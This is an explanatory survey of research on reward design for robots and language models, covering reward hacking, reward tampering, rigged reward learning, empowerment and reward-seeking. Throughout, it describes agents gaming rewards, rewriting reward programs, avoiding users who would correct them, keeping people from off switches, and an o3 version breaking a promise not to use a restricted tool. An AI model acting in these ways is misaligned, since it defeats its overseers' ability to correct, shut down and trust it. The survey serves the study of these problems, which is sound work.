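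Luo and colleagues also found a fix that needs no labels. After each attempt, the simulator returns every object not named in the instruction to its starting position, and Robometer scores the new images, so pulling the upper drawer earns no reward. With this reward, success rose by 14.1 points and wrong-drawer failures rose by only 1.9. A simpler rule, which gave no reward if any other object had moved, failed because successful attempts often nudged the other drawers. The fix requires a simulator and an instruction that names the right objects, unlike "tidy the kitchen."

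Exploiting the reward can also prevent a robot from learning the task at all. In *From Demonstrations to Rewards* (2026), a policy trained on a vision-language model's scores for a nut-assembly task earned more and more predicted reward but never completed the task. In *Dream2Reward*, Zhang, Zeng and colleagues (2026) address this problem with a model that predicts how the robot's observations would change next in a successful attempt. The reward depends on how closely the actual change matches the prediction in direction and size. They report less reward hacking, including on real robots. However, the model learns only from successful demonstrations, which may not exist for newly invented tasks.

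### Changing the reward itself

In reward tampering, an agent changes its reward function. An arm that opens the wrong drawer only exploits a fault in the function. *Designing agent incentives to avoid reward tampering* gives the example of a bug in some versions of Super Mario that lets a player run arbitrary code by making the right sequence of moves. A player could in principle use the bug to redefine the score, while a robot that writes its own reward programs could redefine its reward without one.

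Such a robot might be planning its next 100 attempts at the drawer. If it leaves its reward program alone, it expects to open the drawer 60 times and earn a reward of 60. If it rewrites the program so that standing still earns 1 per attempt, it expects to earn 100. A robot that picks the plan with the largest predicted reward will rewrite the program. But if it scores both plans with its current reward function, it will leave the program alone, because standing still keeps the drawer shut and scores 0.

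*Modeling AGI Safety Frameworks with Causal Influence Diagrams* (2019) describes this solution, called current-reward-function optimisation. The idea goes back at least to Schmidhuber's Gödel machines, a proposed type of agent that could rewrite any part of its own code. The solution applies to agents that predict possible futures and score them. But many robots learn directly from the rewards they receive. If one happened to find a way to set its reward to 1, training would reinforce that behaviour as it would any other success.

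Even a robot that plans ahead might have a current reward function that rewards cheating. If the function is a reward model's score for the camera images, the robot could score well by holding a photograph of an open drawer in front of the camera. If the function counts successes at self-set tasks, the robot's best plan is to set itself very easy ones. Goal GAN prevents this by keeping tasks within a band of difficulty that people, rather than the robot, chose.

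The solution can also make an agent resist correction. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (2019) describes an agent that gathers rocks and a user who could change its reward function. The agent would judge any such change by its present function and count it as a loss, so its best plan is to avoid the user and keep gathering rocks. A household robot with a faulty reward would have the same reason to avoid the person trying to fix it. Another version of the design removes this reason by having the agent plan as if its present reward function will never change.

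A robot that learns its reward by asking people can influence that reward more subtly, by choosing whom to ask. If a parent would tell it to clean the oven and a teenager would tell it not to bother, the robot can get the easier job by asking the teenager. *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* calls a learning process "unriggable" if the agent can't steer it towards a reward that is easier to maximise. The paper proves that a process is unriggable if it works by learning facts about the environment that the agent can't influence. An agreement the household made before the robot asked would be such a fact, but the robot would still need a reliable way to find out what it was.

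In *Self-reward can elicit diverse model personas*, which Zhong (2026) calls a toy project, a language model rated each of its answers from 0 to 9 and received the rating as its reward. Across 60 runs that began with the same model and prompts, the model developed very different habits. In one run, it learned to announce that its answer was complete and deserved full marks. The training didn't directly reward the model for giving higher ratings, so self-praise could spread without the model planning to tamper with its reward.

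### Empowerment and control over people

Rewarding a robot for empowerment could cause trouble even if the robot measured empowerment perfectly and never tampered with the measurement. The robot can bring about fewer outcomes if someone shuts the kitchen door, and none if someone switches the robot off. It therefore has a reason to keep the door open and people away from the switch, whatever the household wants.

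Hayashi and Takahashi (2025), in *Universal AI maximizes Variational Empowerment*, make a broader argument about AIXI, an idealized mathematical agent that considers every computable world and plans perfectly. No computer could run it. Other researchers had argued that agents seek power because it helps them earn reward later. Hayashi and Takahashi argue that power-seeking can also come directly from a drive to keep options open.

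That follows almost directly from the definition of empowerment. Their stronger claim, that AIXI itself maximises empowerment, is less convincing. They study an agent that learns to approximate AIXI, and show that the difference between its policy and the optimal one shrinks to zero. As the difference shrinks, their estimate of the agent's influence becomes more accurate, but not necessarily larger. The paper includes no experiments.

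Existing robot experiments also give robots little incentive to control people. In AntSoccer, the robot earned reward for influencing a ball over a few hundred steps. The concern grows if a robot plans over days and its reward counts influence over everything in the house, which is closer to what a general objective would require.

Christoph Salge and Daniel Polani proposed in 2017 that robots should protect people's empowerment as well as their own. Such a robot would keep the door open because this gives people more places to go, and it would have a reason to leave the off switch within their reach. But more options aren't always better for people. Someone might ask a robot to hide the biscuits, or a parent might ask it to lock the medicine cupboard. If the lock reduces the parent's possible outcomes from 16 to 15, the parent loses 0.09 bits of empowerment despite having asked for the lock.

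People's options can conflict too, as when two people want control of the same thermostat, so someone has to decide how much each person's empowerment counts. The robot would also need to predict what each person could do, including things they never do. This is harder than estimating its own options, which it can learn about by trying them.

### Learning to aim at the grader

When developers train a language model by reinforcement learning, a program or another model usually grades its answers. A model is reward-seeking to the extent that its behaviour depends on what it believes the grader rewards. Reward-seeking is hard to detect because a reward-seeking model and one that follows its developers' wishes behave alike whenever the grader rewards what the developers want.

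Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, separated following a grader's preferences from following those of users or developers by changing what models believed. They trained one copy of a model on invented documents in which a grader preferred one style of code and users or developers preferred another. They trained a second copy on documents with these preferences reversed. The difference in the copies' behavior showed how strongly the model followed the grader.

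The team applied this to versions of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of a training run without safety training. In one test, the model promised a supervisor not to use a restricted tool, then found that it needed the tool to finish its task. The full paper, *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, reports that a late version broke its promise 87% of the time if it had learned that the grader rewarded finishing the task, and 9% if it had learned that the grader rewarded honesty. An earlier version broke it 40% and 24% of the time in the same two cases, so the gap grew from 16 to 78 percentage points. Across 14 coding tests, the tendency to side with the grader also grew during training, while preferences between other authorities changed much less.

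The effect may not occur in all models. In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, vigji (2026) tried to reproduce it in Olmo 3, an open language model with public versions from before and after reinforcement learning, but did not find it. Olmo 3 and o3 were trained differently, so both results could be correct.

Training on a wide variety of tasks may encourage reward-seeking. In *Physics of RL*'s simple mathematical model, a learner handles each attempt either with a skill specific to that task or by reasoning about what the grader will reward. With 100 different tasks, the learner can practice each specific skill on only one task, but it can practice reasoning about the grader on all 100. If this reasoning gives an advantage on average and transfers between tasks at least as well as the specific skills do, enough variety will make it dominant even if it was rare at first.

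The model leaves a lot out and assumes, for example, that a learner that reasons about the grader doesn't benefit from improving a task-specific skill. A commenter also points out that arithmetic is useful across many tasks without being reward-seeking, so a variety of tasks could favour harmless general skills over reward-seeking.

Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by van der Weij and colleagues, presents a more formal framework for measuring which training pressures make a trait more common. They report that tests on several models and training methods supported it. The framework predicts that, for a fixed amount of computing, more varied training favours strategies that work across environments, such as seeking reward.

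The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) uses a related rule to predict how common a language model's behaviours will become. Each round of training strengthens a behaviour by

Δθ = k × p × A,

where p is the share of attempts that show it, A is its average reward advantage and k depends on the training method. A behaviour in 1% of attempts with an advantage of 1 gets the same push as one in 10% of attempts with an advantage of 0.1. This predicted changes more accurately than the starting frequency alone. A rare habit of reasoning about graders could therefore spread if it paid well enough.

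None of this work involved robots. A small network that turns camera images into joint movements may have no concept of a grader. The language models that set tasks for RATs or write rewards in ELEVATE are more likely to have one, since they were trained on text about how people train AI. If the prediction about variety also holds for robots, researchers face a dilemma, because they also hope to produce general skills through varied practice.

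### Byrnes's case for a field of reward design

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, argues in *We need a field of Reward Function Design* that too few people study which rewards would make a very capable agent safe. Like Silver and Sutton, he expects AI research to return to agents that learn mainly by reinforcement. He thinks today's reward functions would make such agents ruthless.

In *"The Era of Experience" has an unsolved technical alignment problem*, Byrnes criticises Silver and Sutton's plan to adjust an agent's reward in response to user feedback. Feedback can't select a safe reward if every reward the system can express would make a powerful agent dangerous. A commenter on *Physics of RL* suggests that, in an extreme case, an agent with Silver and Sutton's fitness reward, based on heart rate, sleep and steps, could force its user to exercise and stop anyone from turning it off.

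Byrnes thinks the underlying problem is that most reward functions depend only on an agent's behaviour and its effects. Suppose a robot loses reward whenever someone sees a broken glass. It can avoid the penalty by handling glasses carefully or by hiding the pieces, and it gets the same reward either way.

Byrnes's main example of a better kind of reward is human social instinct. People often behave well when nobody is watching, and he thinks this is partly because just imagining a friend's approval feels good. In his account, the brain's reward depends on a person's thoughts as well as on what happens. Curiosity rewards already depend on the agent's predictions, but a reward for kindness would have to detect thoughts about other people inside a learned network. Byrnes has ideas about how the brain does this but no finished design.

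One objection is that human instincts are a poor guarantee of good behavior, since plenty of people are cruel and a robot might have far more power than any one person. Byrnes accepts that human drives can go badly wrong when they are too strong or too weak, but he claims they show that a less ruthless kind of agent is possible.

Others suggest searching for good rewards in simulated societies, much as Singh and colleagues searched for rewards that helped agents eat. Byrnes agrees that some settings would need trial and error, but thinks theory must first identify a set of rewards that includes some good ones. Searching in simulation could also go wrong, for example by selecting rewards that make agents care about each other but not about people.

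Results from OpenAI suggest that ordinary training may do better than Byrnes expects. Its researchers added a small amount of data on good conduct, such as concern for human welfare, to a language model's reinforcement learning. The model improved on dozens of other tests, including tests for reward hacking and deception. It may have learned to behave well in general, but a reward-seeking model could also improve by working out which answers score well, so the results don't settle the disagreement.

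### Limits, approval and doubt

A fixed constraint outside the learned reward works even if the reward is wrong. A motor controller that caps force would have stopped the simulated care robot from pressing so hard on its patient. A penalty inside the reward is weaker, because other rewards can outweigh it. Storing the reward program where the robot can't edit it would also prevent the simplest kind of tampering. But a force limit won't stop a robot from opening the wrong drawer, and no list of constraints can cover every mistake of that kind.

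People could instead approve each new reward before a robot trains on it. In *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling*, Leike, Krueger and colleagues (2018) proposed learning the reward function from interaction with the user, since users often can't state exactly what they want. Whoever approves a reward has to watch attempts, because reading a reward program or testing a reward model's average accuracy can miss errors like Robometer's. With Luo and colleagues' check, a person might spend 40 minutes watching 120 attempts of 20 seconds each. If a robot invented 50 rewards a week, checking them all would take about 33 hours. The check also covers only what the robot does before training, and training can produce new behaviour.

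A robot that is uncertain about its goal has a reason to ask. Suppose it finds a pile of old papers and estimates a 60% chance that the owner wants them thrown out. Throwing them out has a value of 10 if the owner wants that and −50 if not, an average of −14. If the robot asks first, it throws them out only when the owner says yes, so the average is 6, or 5 after subtracting 1 for the interruption. The robot therefore asks. Such a robot also has less reason to resist correction, because it can learn about its goal from being corrected.

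This protection disappears if the robot is too confident. If it wrongly puts the chance at 99%, throwing the papers out looks worth 9.4 and asking looks worth only 8.9, so it doesn't ask. A robot that trusted Robometer's scores could make the same mistake with the drawers, since it would have no reason to check which one the person meant.
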